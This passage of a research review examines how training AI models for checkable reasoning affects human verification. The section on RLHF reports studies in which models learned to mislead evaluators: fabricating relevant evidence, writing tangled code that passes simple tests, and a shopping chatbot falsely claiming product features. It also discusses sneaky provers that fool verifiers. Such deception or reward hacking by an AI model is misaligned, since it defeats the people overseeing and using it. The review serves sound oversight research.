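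Sullivan and Koller also ran each kind of training five times from different random starting points and tested whether the resulting models could follow one another's reasoning. For the same two models, the versions trained on correct answers did this less well than the versions trained by imitation. If closely related models can have trouble following one another's reasoning, success with one weak model is limited evidence about other models and even weaker evidence about people.

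### Which reasoning people find clear

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared people's ratings of reasoning with its value as training material for models. The questions were about events that overlap in time, each with a short list of facts that contained the answer. The researchers used four kinds of reasoning:

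- the original traces from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering;
- summaries of those traces in fewer than 100 words;
- explanations that another model wrote afterwards, when it already had R1's trace and answer;
- short derivations from an algorithm that picked out the relevant facts, which the researchers could verify as correct.

They recruited 100 people online, 25 for each kind of example, and showed each person five examples of that kind. After each example, participants used 5-point scales to rate whether they could predict the next steps in the reasoning, follow them, understand the conclusion and see that it agreed with the facts. At the end, they rated how demanding and frustrating the task was.

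| Kind of reasoning | "I could follow each step" (out of 5) | Mental demand (out of 5) | Value as training material |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's original traces | 3.46 | 4.65 | Best for three of four models |
| Summaries | 4.54 | 2.87 | Better than the derivations |
| Later explanations | 4.28 | 2.92 | Better than the derivations |
| Verified derivations | 4.84 | 2.31 | Worst of the four kinds |

R1's traces also had the lowest scores on the other questions about clarity. The difference from the verified derivations was statistically significant on every scale. The workload results are less reliable. The paper reports no significant difference in mental demand between R1's traces and the summaries, which is hard to reconcile with scores of 4.65 and 2.87 from groups of 25.

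The smallest of the four trained models, with about a billion parameters, gained the most from R1's traces. A weak model therefore doesn't necessarily do better with the text that people find clearest. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should choose reasoning for its effect on performance and produce separate explanations for users.

This is good evidence that text can be useful for training a model without being clear to people, but weaker evidence about transfer from models to people, because the two had different tasks. The models learned from a large set of examples and then answered new questions, while the people read five examples and rated how clear they were. A long, wandering trace might teach a model several ways to approach a problem, but someone judging one answer may not need any of them.

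The participants did not have to look for errors either, so the study does not show that they would have checked the summaries more accurately. A summary can read well because it leaves out the step where the reasoning went wrong.

### Which displays help people find errors

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, did have people look for errors. The researchers displayed the same solutions to GSM8K problems in four ways. The simplest was ordinary text. Another split the text into steps that readers could move through with buttons. A third looked like a computer program, with a panel that tracked the value of each variable. The last was a graph, with quantities as boxes and calculations as the lines between them.

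The 125 undergraduates in the final sample each saw only one kind of display. They judged ten solutions with no time limit and had to name the wrong step in any solution they thought was wrong. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, each of a different kind, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or an invented fact.

| Display | Correct verdicts | Wrong step located | Average time per solution |
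|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text in interactive steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

A participant who rejected every solution without reading it would have scored 90% on verdicts, more than any group achieved. The verdict scores could therefore reflect greater suspicion as well as better checking. Locating the wrong step is a much better test, because the solutions had four to seven steps, so a guess would usually be wrong. The 19-point gap between the graph and plain text on this test is strong evidence that people found errors more easily with the graph.

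The study cannot show whether the displays also made people reject good solutions, because each person saw only one correct solution. Differences among the three interactive displays were not significant, and neither were the differences in time. The paper also appears to contain a copying mistake, since it gives the same overall test result for verdicts, error location and time. The comparisons with plain text have separate figures, which show that all three interactive displays did significantly better on verdicts and error location.

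It is unclear which feature helped. Besides the step-by-step controls or the graph, the interactive displays kept the problem next to the solution, summarised the problem's key quantities and gave each quantity its own colour. Any of these could help a reader notice that a solution uses the wrong number.

However, highlighting can also make people accept more errors. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, prompted models to mark the key facts in a question and the places in the answer that used them, and an interface showed the matching passages in colour. The researchers gave each of 63 students ten responses to arithmetic and reading questions, either with the highlights or as the same text without them. Half of the responses in the pool were correct, and students had at most two minutes per response.

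| Measure | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Incorrect responses accepted | 45.2% | 27.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 69.7% | 75.5% |
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |

The paper reports accuracy separately for correct and incorrect responses, and the false acceptance rates and balanced accuracies were calculated from those figures. With about 32 students per format, the 6-point gain on correct responses could be chance. The 17-point rise in false acceptance is less likely to be chance, but its margin of error is about 13 points either way.

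Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights should still improve accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. Their figures imply that highlights improve accuracy only when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Even then, people accept more wrong answers with highlights. If 900 of 1,000 responses were correct, people would accept about 45 of the 100 wrong ones with highlights and about 28 without.

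The models were more accurate when they added the same marks while answering, by 2 to 3 percentage points on average for most kinds of task. So one format can help a model solve problems while making its remaining mistakes harder for people to catch. The study had models write answers, not check them, so it does not show whether the marks would also mislead a weak verifier.

Colour was part of a successful display in one study but increased errors in the other. The time limit probably doesn't explain this, since people in both studies spent about a minute or less on each item. The difference between the tasks is a more likely reason. Zhou and colleagues' participants met an error in almost every solution and had to name the step containing it, so they had a reason to use the colours to trace each number back to the problem. Nguyen and colleagues' participants could simply accept a response,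 and some may have taken the highlights as a sign that it was well supported.

So a clear presentation doesn't guarantee that people will check an answer better. The averages in Kirchner and colleagues' main study cannot show whether the helpful prover's later solutions made people better at finding errors, as the graph did, or more willing to accept whatever they read, as the highlights apparently did.

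### Length, repetition and where to look

In Roytburg and colleagues' study, longer traces tended to have higher transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.68. Traces from three of the models with the highest transfer utility averaged between 3,783 and 4,767 tokens. A token is roughly three-quarters of a word, so a person reading at Brysbaert's average speed would need 12 to 15 minutes for one of those traces. The most concise model's traces averaged 686 tokens, which would still take about two minutes to read, nearly three times the time limit in Kirchner and colleagues' main study.

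A weak model can process a text of this length quickly, but a person with 45 seconds would have to skip most of it. Transfer utility doesn't account for reading time, so a model trained to maximise transfer utility might produce traces that a hurried reader couldn't use.

But longer text does not always help weak models. Roytburg and colleagues cite evidence that wordy traces can make weak models worse at overseeing stronger ones. The translator in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* tended to write shorter solutions as it trained against its verifier. A model finishing the work may need more text than one only checking it. If so, the checking task is the better guide to what a human checker needs.

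Traces that repeat themselves or change direction can also have high transfer utility, but people often find these traits an obstacle. Kimi K2 Thinking had the highest transfer utility of the twelve models, although its traces were the second most repetitive. QwQ-32B came fourth, although its traces changed direction the most. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors in long traces reported losing track of how the premises led to the conclusion when a model corrected itself, followed several branches or went back to change an earlier step. They found wordy traces less coherent, but abrupt jumps also confused them, so simply deleting text would not have solved the problem.

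These are participants' own accounts, not measurements of how many errors they missed. Participants also read in different ways. Some began with the overall plan, others with the main assumptions or results, and one looked for errors where the model repeated itself, taking repetition as a sign of difficulty.

Readers may get little help from the wording when deciding which steps to check. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, estimated how much each step changed a model's chance of reaching its final answer by having the model finish the problem many times from before and after the step. In one trace, two steps both began with the thought that there might be an error somewhere. The first made no difference, while the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Model judges that saw only the text could identify steps that changed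 the chance to some extent, but much less well than the quality of the data would allow.

Du and colleagues tested no people, and a step that changes what a model does next is not always one that a proof depends on. Still, their result is a problem for anyone who hopes to check a long trace by reading only the parts that look important. Even written reasoning that is short enough to read does not always help people. In Zhu and colleagues' study, it helped the model checkers but not the students.

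Layout is the clearest example of something people need that the usual training would miss. A verifier that reads text receives the words and symbols in order, without a graph, and doesn't have to scroll back to find the problem. Zhou and colleagues helped people find errors without changing the reasoning, so the verifier's score would not have reflected the improvement. A prover could learn to write solutions that software can display as a graph, but researchers would have to test the display on people to find out whether it helped.

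## Does training against a model of human judgement teach a system to fool people?

A verifier's score can miss features of an answer that help people. It can also reward features that mislead them, and training will then make those features more common.

Suppose a model could write 1,000 wrong answers to a question (all the numbers here are invented). People would accept 100 of them. The stand-in for human judgement would also accept 100, including 60 of the ones people would accept. Before training, the model picks among the wrong answers at random, so people accept 10% of them. Training rewards answers the stand-in accepts, until the model picks only among those 100 wrong answers. People now accept 60% of the wrong answers it writes. If the two sets had shared only 10 answers, as expected by chance, people would still accept 10%, and training would not have made the model better at fooling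 them.

So training against a stand-in that closely imitates human judgement is riskier, unless something else in the training penalises wrong answers. Developers often train models against such a stand-in. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their judgements, and the main model then learns to write answers with high predicted ratings.

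### Readers and programmers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the text. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests.

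The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's verdicts about arguments of this kind, and the other on data from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two simplest tests.

| Reward | False acceptance rate before training | False acceptance rate after | All errors before | All errors after |
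|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After the models were trained, the share of answers people accepted rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were barely more accurate. With the first reading reward, people made more errors than they would have by tossing a coin.

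Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Harder questions therefore cannot explain the rise, though they might explain some of the changes in Kirchner and colleagues' main study. Each of Wen and colleagues' experiments had about 100 questions that the model got wrong both times, which gives a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way if each answer received one verdict. All three increases are larger than that. The programming result depends on only ten students, however. Nine of them made more errors after the model was trained, but the test across individuals only just reached significance (p = 0.049).

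The students made more errors when checking the trained model's programs, even though they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test that the student wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but it had clearly separated parts and its error was easy to find. In general, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer separate functions, more tangled logic, and fewer of the edge-case mistakes that students looked for first.

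In the reading task, the untrained model often argued for one answer and then for the other, or invented evidence that had nothing to do with its choice. The trained model kept its argument consistent and invented evidence that was more relevant to its choice.

### Why two tests were a good imitation of a person

Wen and colleagues chose the two-test reward after seeing that the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers defined a problem's simplest tests as the ones that most of the untrained model's programs could pass.

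Whether a program passed the two tests correlated at 0.59 with the students' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one student's verdicts and another's. Whether the program was actually correct correlated at only 0.49. As a stand-in for the students, the tests therefore captured something about how students judge programs beyond whether the programs work.

That is an excellent result by most standards for replacing human evaluators. But a correct program passes every official test, including the two simplest, so this stand-in's only mistakes are accepting wrong programs. A model that can't solve a problem can still earn the full reward by handling the simple cases, and those are the cases a student is likely to try.

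As a control, the researchers also trained models on true correctness. A reading answer earned reward only if it was right, and a program only if it passed all the official tests. People judged answers to 160 of the questions. The models became more accurate, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

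In the reading control, however, the explanations were generally unconvincing and people often chose "unsure", which counted as not accepting the answer. The false acceptance rate was therefore lower partly because some people couldn't tell whether the answer was right, rather than because they had found the mistake. The benefit was clearer in the programming control, because the students became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better.

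### The dispute over the setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the blog track of the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs in the training code made these rewards unrealistic and easy to exploit. They found different problems in the three experiments.

| Experiment | Alleged flaw in the reward | Alleged flaw in the model's input |
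|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | The reward model never received the text, in its own training or when scoring | The code cut the text so short that about 88% of questions had no clear answer |
| Reading, general preferences | The reward model did not receive the text when scoring | The same cut |
| Programming | The grader received at most 384 tokens of each program | The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions |

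The texts average about 5,000 tokens, and the code kept roughly the first tenth. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the part that was kept was enough to settle each question. In their test, the published starting model chose answer B 88.5% of the time. Without the full text, a model can do little except guess, and a reward model cannot tell a real quotation from an invented one. Training could still make the arguments more persuasive.

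For programming, they suggest that the length limit encouraged dense code, which would be harder for people to read. They did not test this and would be "somewhat surprised" if such problems explained most of the effect on programming.

They re-ran one experiment, reading with general preferences. Using the original setup, they reproduced the training result, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full text to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%.

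A further run kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened texts and a reward model that could not see the text. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains why the original model could not learn to answer correctly. But accuracy didn't fall, so this run showed no reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define as a rising reward with falling accuracy. The older model or the old prompts must therefore have contributed to the original reward hacking, although the paper's summary attributes it entirely to the missing information. The new prompts, for example, told both models that a fact checker would mark which quotations were genuine, which would discourage invented evidence.

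No people judged answers in the re-run. It also measured something different from the original claim, which was that people accept more wrong answers while accuracy stays about the same. A model whose accuracy stays at chance while its reward rises could still be learning to mislead.

Even the run in which accuracy rose to 72% does not show whether the remaining mistakes became more convincing. Suppose they did, by as much as in the original experiment. Of 1,000 answers, 510 would be wrong before training, and people would accept 238 of them. After training, 280 would be wrong, and people would accept 197. People would accept fewer wrong answers in total, but each wrong answer would be much more likely to fool them. The re-run is still good evidence that a model with enough information learns to be right, which is a real benefit.

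### The reply, and what survives

One version of the critique includes a reply from Wen's team. They say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because they wanted to study the effects of flawed supervision, and that they neither told the models to deceive anyone nor rewarded deception directly. They say they left out the text to represent people who lack the time to check a long article. They also say that common training software cuts inputs short, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have the same problem.

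The point about time has some merit. At Brysbaert's average speed, three minutes is enough to read about a fifth of a 5,000-token text, so the people in the study could not have read it all either. But they could look up a quotation, and their comments show that they sometimes rejected an argument because the text did not support it. The reward model could not check an argument against the text. According to the original paper, people with no time limit gave the verdicts used to train the first reading reward.

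Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these choices. A table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the text. But it also omits the text from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of it, so readers could hardly have learned from the table that the reward model lacked the text. The paper describes its methods as standard and innocuous, and few developers would knowingly train a model to answer questions about a text while withholding most of it.

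The criticism therefore seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has an effect this large on reading questions, but neither side disputes that people accepted more wrong answers after training. A setup with missing information is a fair test of a narrower claim, that training against a stand-in with no access to the truth can produce text that misleads both the stand-in and people. The programming result is better evidence for this claim because the reward's weakness was deliberate and openly described, although the result comes from only ten students and nobody has repeated the experiment without the length limits.

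Chandna and colleagues also accept the general worry. They think it is clear in theory that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

Other experiments found similar effects when the evaluator lacked information. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise shoppers who could not see all the product details. A larger language model played the shopper and rated each conversation immediately afterwards. During training, its ratings rose while the real value of its purchases fell below zero, so it would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that RLHF raised the share of top ratings to more than 80% and made several kinds of misleading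 language more common, including claims without evidence.

Liang and colleagues largely removed the problem by simulating what happened after the purchase and asking for the rating only then. This gave the evaluator information that the chatbot could not distort, so the evaluator did not need better judgement. Both the ratings and the real value rose, and people in an online study also did better with the chatbot trained this way.

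### Fixed and retrained stand-ins

Checkability training also rewards a model for convincing a stand-in, but it differs from the experiments on reading and programming in several ways.

| | Wen and colleagues' imperfect rewards | Checkability training |
|---|---|---|
| What the stand-in learns from | Human judgements, or two simple tests in place of learning | Known answers |
| Does it change during training? | No | Yes, after every round |
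| Does a convincing wrong answer earn reward? | Yes | Only in the sneaky role |

In Kirchner and colleagues' main run, the helpful prover lost reward for a wrong solution that the verifier scored above average, and lost more the higher the score (last row). Its reward therefore depended on the answer key directly, as well as through the verifier. Wen and colleagues' models had no such penalty.

Retraining the reward model helps even when the labels do not come from an answer key. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF, collecting new preferences on the model's latest answers before each round. A reward model with seven billion parameters stood in for the human labellers, and much smaller reward models were trained to imitate it. With only one round, long training pushed the large model's rating of the answers below zero,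 but the ratings stayed positive with retraining.

The most reliable method was to keep the data from every round and restart the main model from its original state each time, much as checkability training does. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and the small reward models remained somewhat exploitable after the fourth.

However, Wolf and colleagues measured success by the judgement of the simulated labeller. Retraining made the small reward models agree more closely with that labeller, including on any answers it misjudged. If the labellers were people, a reward model that did perfectly on this measure would accept exactly what people accept. A model trained against it would still benefit from tricks that work on people, though no longer from tricks that work only on the reward model.

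### When the verifier stops improving

A verifier can stop improving because it has become hard to fool or because it can't learn any more. In the first case, the prover may pose little risk to people, at least with as much training as the researchers tried. In the second, the verifier becomes a fixed stand-in for people, with known weaknesses, and more training in the sneaky role will produce more solutions that fool it. How many of those solutions also fool people depends on how many of the verifier's weaknesses people share, which nobody has measured well.

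The helpful prover is better protected against learning to fool people than Wen and colleagues' models were, even when its verifier no longer improves, because it still loses reward for convincing mistakes on its training problems. But it can keep raising its reward on correct solutions by adopting a style that the verifier scores highly, whether or not the style helps a reader. On new problems, its wrong answers would have the same style, which could make people more willing to accept them.

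Developers could track how many training steps the sneaky prover needs to fool the verifier in each round. If that number stops rising while the prover still fools the verifier, further rounds are unlikely to make the solutions easier for people to check.

### When nobody knows the answers

Checkability training needs known answers to penalize convincing mistakes and to label the verifier's training data. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and mention some possible ways around it.

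One option is to train on problems with known answers and hope that the prover's legible style carries over to other subjects. The verifier would get no corrections in those subjects, so further training against it there would resemble training against a fixed reward. Another option is to reward consistency, for example by checking whether several attempts reach the same answer. This catches random slips, but a model that makes the same mistake every time would pass.

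The remaining option is to have people label the solutions. A wrong solution that fools both the verifier and the people then goes into the training data labelled as correct. The next verifier learns to give such solutions high scores, and the prover learns to write more of them. Each round of retraining would therefore remove only the tricks that people can see through.

If training taught the prover to fool people, the usual measurements would not reveal it. The verifier would agree with its human labels more and more often, and people would accept more of the prover's solutions. To find out whether those solutions were right, developers would need some labels based on something other than the same quick human judgement, such as what happened when someone acted on the answer.

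## Would the result hold for experts, for lay people, and with more time?

Kirchner and colleagues tested one group of checkers, with one time limit, on one kind of problem. They acknowledge that the problems are relatively easy and the solutions fairly standard. Most adults can do this mathematics, so time was the contractors' main limit. The researchers intended this, and told contractors in the instructions that they might not have time to read everything and that this was "by design".

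The result may not hold for readers who cannot follow the mathematics, or for experts with plenty of time. No study appears to have had either group check solutions from models trained for checkability. Research on how people read proofs, repair programs and mark olympiad solutions gives some idea of what to expect.

### Too little time or too little knowledge

To catch an error, a checker has to read the step that contains it and recognise that the step is wrong:

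chance of catching an error = chance of reading the wrong step × chance of recognising the error

In an invented example, a hurried adult gets through 60% of the steps and recognises 90% of the errors in them, while a novice with unlimited time reads every step but recognises only 54% of the errors. Both catch 54% of all the errors. Removing the time limit would raise the adult's share to 90%, but more time wouldn't help the novice, who has already read every step.

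Better writing can help people read more of the steps or recognise more of the errors in the steps they read. If shorter solutions let the adult read 80% of the steps, the adult catches 72% of errors instead of 54%. That gain disappears without a time limit, because the adult then reads every step in either version. If smaller steps make errors easier to recognise, the gain remains however much time people have, and the novice benefits too.

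The main study's accuracy figures cannot separate these two kinds of improvement, because everyone had the same 45 seconds. But the contractors reached correct verdicts faster in later rounds, which suggests that at least part of the improvement came from saving time, and that part would shrink with a longer time limit.

The verifier is more like a novice than a hurried adult. It processes every word of a solution, and Kirchner and colleagues attribute its limit to capability, assuming that it could not solve the problems alone even with unlimited training data. But it has had far more practice than most novices, because it trained on marked solutions to tens of thousands of similar problems.

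In the main study, a model with limited ability stood in for people with limited time, and the solutions still became easier for those people to check. Such a model may not be a better stand-in for people who lack knowledge, because the model and the people may lack different knowledge. A small model may be unreliable at arithmetic, while a patient reading a diagnosis doesn't know what a normal test result is, and breaking the explanation into smaller steps will not supply that fact.

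### Without a time limit

People may not use extra time. In the experiment with interactive displays, students who saw plain text had no time limit but spent only about a minute per solution. They missed the wrong step far more often than students who saw a graph. So presentation can matter even without a time limit, although that experiment changed the layout and not the wording.

With harder mathematics, people can take a long time and still be wrong. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed eight undergraduates who were learning to write proofs. Each judged four short arguments for the theorem that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. By the researchers' analysis, only one was a valid proof. The students had no time limit, and later reread all four arguments together.

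| Stage | Right | Wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of first reading | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| End of first reading | 18 | 9 | 5 |
| Start of second reading | 23 | 7 | 2 |
| End of second reading | 26 | 6 | 0 |

The share of right judgements rose from 46% to 81%. Selden and Selden compare the first figure to chance, but that figure counts "unsure" as a failure. Of the 23 definite initial judgements, 65% were right. Most of the improvement came from unsure students reaching a decision, which they had to do by the end. Wrong judgements fell only from eight to six. In all six, a student accepted a flawed argument, so the final false acceptance rate was 25%.

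Besides more time, the students had help from the interviewer, who also taught their course. The interviewer's questions led them to reread the text, and Selden and Selden attribute much of the improvement to these exchanges. One student spent 15 minutes on the first argument and still wrongly accepted it.

At first, the students did worst on an argument that proves the converse of the theorem. It assumes that 3 divides n, which is what it should prove. Most of its steps are fine, so a reader checking line by line can easily miss the problem. One student liked this argument and said she could "see it better than the rest". Only the two students who had proved the theorem themselves noticed that the argument proved the converse.

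The sneaky prover's later solution about Shawna's father has a similar flaw. Its arithmetic is right, but it misreads the problem. More time helps readers catch such an error only if they use it to reread the question. Writing each step more clearly may not help, and could even make the wrong argument more appealing.

### What experts do differently

Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, compared 18 first-year mathematics students with 12 research mathematicians. Both groups judged six short arguments, including the four from Selden and Selden, while a camera recorded their eye movements. They had no time limit, and the time they took did not differ significantly between groups. The published figures imply that each group averaged about two minutes per argument.

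The mathematicians reliably rejected the three arguments that contained clear mistakes, but the students did not. Since both groups spent about the same amount of time, the difference must come mostly from what the mathematicians knew and how they read.

The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. Both groups spent about six minutes on the formulas across all six arguments, but the mathematicians spent roughly two minutes longer on the words, which carry most of the logic. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often. Inglis and Alcock take this as a sign that they were working out the unstated reasons why one line follows from another.

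Experts don't always reconstruct the author's reasoning when they fill such a gap. In *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, Weber (2008) observed eight mathematicians, who used informal arguments and examples as well as formal reasoning. An expert can therefore accept a step because it is true, even if the text gives no good reason for it.

The mathematicians also disagreed with one another. In Weber's study, all eight gave the same verdict on only two of the four arguments from Selden and Selden. One mathematician dissented on the third, and two dissented on the fourth. Inglis and Alcock found large disagreements on three of their six arguments, two of which came from the same set of four. Professional mathematicians may therefore defend some of the students' "wrong" answers.

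The mathematicians split six to six on one argument about limits and the number e. One objected that the author had not made clear which definitions the argument relied on. Another thought the argument was probably valid but left many assumptions unstated. More explicit steps could have helped these experts, because they disagreed about the missing ones.

Legibility is harder to measure for experts. Kirchner and colleagues could score every verdict against a known numerical answer. But there may be no agreement on whether a proof explains enough, and two competent readers can reach different verdicts even if neither has overlooked anything.

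### Who gains from smaller steps?

Experts might gain less than other people from spelled-out solutions, because they can supply missing steps themselves. The extra text might even slow them down. At Brysbaert's average reading speed, 50 unnecessary words take about 13 seconds to read, which matters a great deal with a 45-second limit but very little without one. Spelled-out solutions might also make lay readers more confident without making them more accurate.

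*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a separate study from the RLHF experiments, tests some of these predictions. In it, 11 experts and 19 non-experts repaired faulty programs that GPT-4 had written. Six of the experts had won medals at national or international olympiads in informatics. The non-experts could solve medium-level practice problems but hardly any hard ones.

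The programmers received either GPT-4's original program or a version that a model had split into smaller functions, each with its own purpose. The researchers checked that both versions gave the same outputs on test cases, to make sure that splitting the program had not also repaired it. The model learned how to split programs from a few examples of human repair work, which included programmers' comments on what had helped or hindered them.

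| | Original program | Split program | Speed-up from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, fully repaired | 56.7% | 90.0% | 2.4 times |
| Non-experts, fully repaired | 30.0% | 63.3% | 3.3 times |

With 30 test problems, both groups repaired the equivalent of ten more programs when the programs were split. The experts' failures fell from 13 to 3 and the non-experts' from 21 to 11, so the experts gained at least as much. Non-experts with the split programs did about as well as experts without them. There was no sign that the extra structure slowed the experts down.

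But these problems were hard for the experts too. Without help, they spent more than an hour on the task and still failed to repair over 40% of the programs. Splitting made little difference to non-experts on the easier problems, which they could repair in under 25 minutes. The benefit may therefore depend more on how hard a problem is for someone than on whether they are an expert. A mathematician with plenty of time would probably gain almost nothing from a clearer solution to a grade-school problem, but could gain a lot from a clearer research proof.

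The study is less informative about how well people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. Every participant was asked to repair a faulty program, so there is no false acceptance rate. Wen and colleagues also note that they did not test programs with subtle errors that people tend to overlook, and that their non-experts were much more skilled than beginners.

It does offer evidence that people are poor judges of what helps them. When people compared two ways of splitting a program without trying to repair either, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-4, given examples of past repairs, picked it 78.1% of the time. So lay readers' reports that a solution seems clearer are weak evidence that they will check it more accurately. The student who preferred the proof of the converse is a small example of the same problem.

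The split programs also helped models. GPT-3.5 correctly judged 6.1% of GPT-4's programs on one set of problems in their original form, and 22.4% after splitting. A format learned from human repair improved a weak model's judgements, which is the reverse of the transfer in Kirchner and colleagues' work. However, scores so far below 50% suggest that GPT-3.5 was accepting almost every faulty program, so some of the gain could come from its rejecting more programs overall.

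### Mathematics that is hard for experts

Even checking a solution to an olympiad problem takes experts hours. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to recent competition problems from three leading models of the time. Annotators, most of whom had advanced training in mathematics, marked all 1,860 steps. They had the official solutions to compare against, and reviewers checked each annotation in three rounds.

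The work took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution. The 15,983 verdicts in Kirchner and colleagues' main study took at most 200 hours in total, since contractors had up to 45 seconds for each.

The annotators counted a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake or lacked enough justification. By that standard, 42% of the steps were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout. A reader who checked only a few steps of a flawed solution could easily miss the errors.

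Pandit and colleagues also tested 29 models as checkers. They report balanced accuracy and a second score that penalises a large gap between a checker's accuracy on right steps and its accuracy on wrong ones. The two acceptance rates below are calculated from these scores, assuming that each model leaned toward accepting steps, as the paper reports for the weaker checkers.

| Model checker | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
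|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 90% |

The models perform similarly on correct steps but differ greatly in how many wrong steps they catch. Size alone doesn't explain this, since a model with 20 billion parameters caught far more errors than one with 70 billion. The weak checkers resemble the students in Selden and Selden's study, whose final mistakes all came from accepting flawed arguments. A wrong step looks fine to a checker that lacks the knowledge to see the error.

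A verifier like this would be useless for checkability training at first, because it accepts nearly everything and so gives the prover no extra reward for writing clearly. Training could improve the verifier, and newer small models may be better at verifying to begin with. But the labels for training on proofs would have to come from hours of expert work, from a strong model that also makes mistakes, or from a formal proof checker.

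Pandit and colleagues gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a solution that would need rigorous checking at every step. Lean did that checking for the proof that Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026. Torres gives its length as about 17 million lines, so a mathematician reading one line per second would need about 4,700 hours. At that length, even experts are short of time, as the contractors were.

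Readers would need a far shorter version of the proof, in ordinary mathematical language, to understand the argument. An error in that version could mislead them about why the theorem is true, but not about whether it is true, because Lean has already checked the formal proof. Most research arguments have no formal version, so readers have to rely on the explanation both to understand the argument and to judge whether it is correct.

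### When the person may get a check wrong

Another way to save an expert's time is to let them question the model and check only selected details. Zhang and colleagues analyse this as an interactive proof, an exchange in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. Their verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes, whereas the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check perfectly.

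The claim stays fixed while the person asks for details and checks them. One failed check leads to rejection. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold chosen in advance. The value of a passed check depends on two numbers:

- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly;
- *c* is the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly.

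In the worst case, every check that the person gets wrong ends in a pass. This gives

chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − c × (1 − q)

Multiplying this bound over all the checks gives an upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim. A true claim must also pass every check. If an honest model gives an adequate answer with probability at least *a*, the chance of accepting a true claim after n similar checks is at least (a × c)ⁿ. More checks therefore make the person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one.

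Zhang and colleagues work through an example in which a model gives an answer for the product of two 20-by-20 tables of numbers. A person checking the answer could redo the whole multiplication or use a quick test, which multiplies the tables by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. If the answer is wrong, each test has at least a 50% chance of detecting the error. The aim is to accept a wrong answer at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time.

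| | One full check | Five quick tests |
|---|---|---|
| Person carries out each check correctly (assumed) | 93.8% | About 99% |
| False claim passes a correctly executed check, at most | 0% | 50% |
| False claim accepted overall, at most | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| True claim accepted overall, at least | 93.8% | 91.1% |

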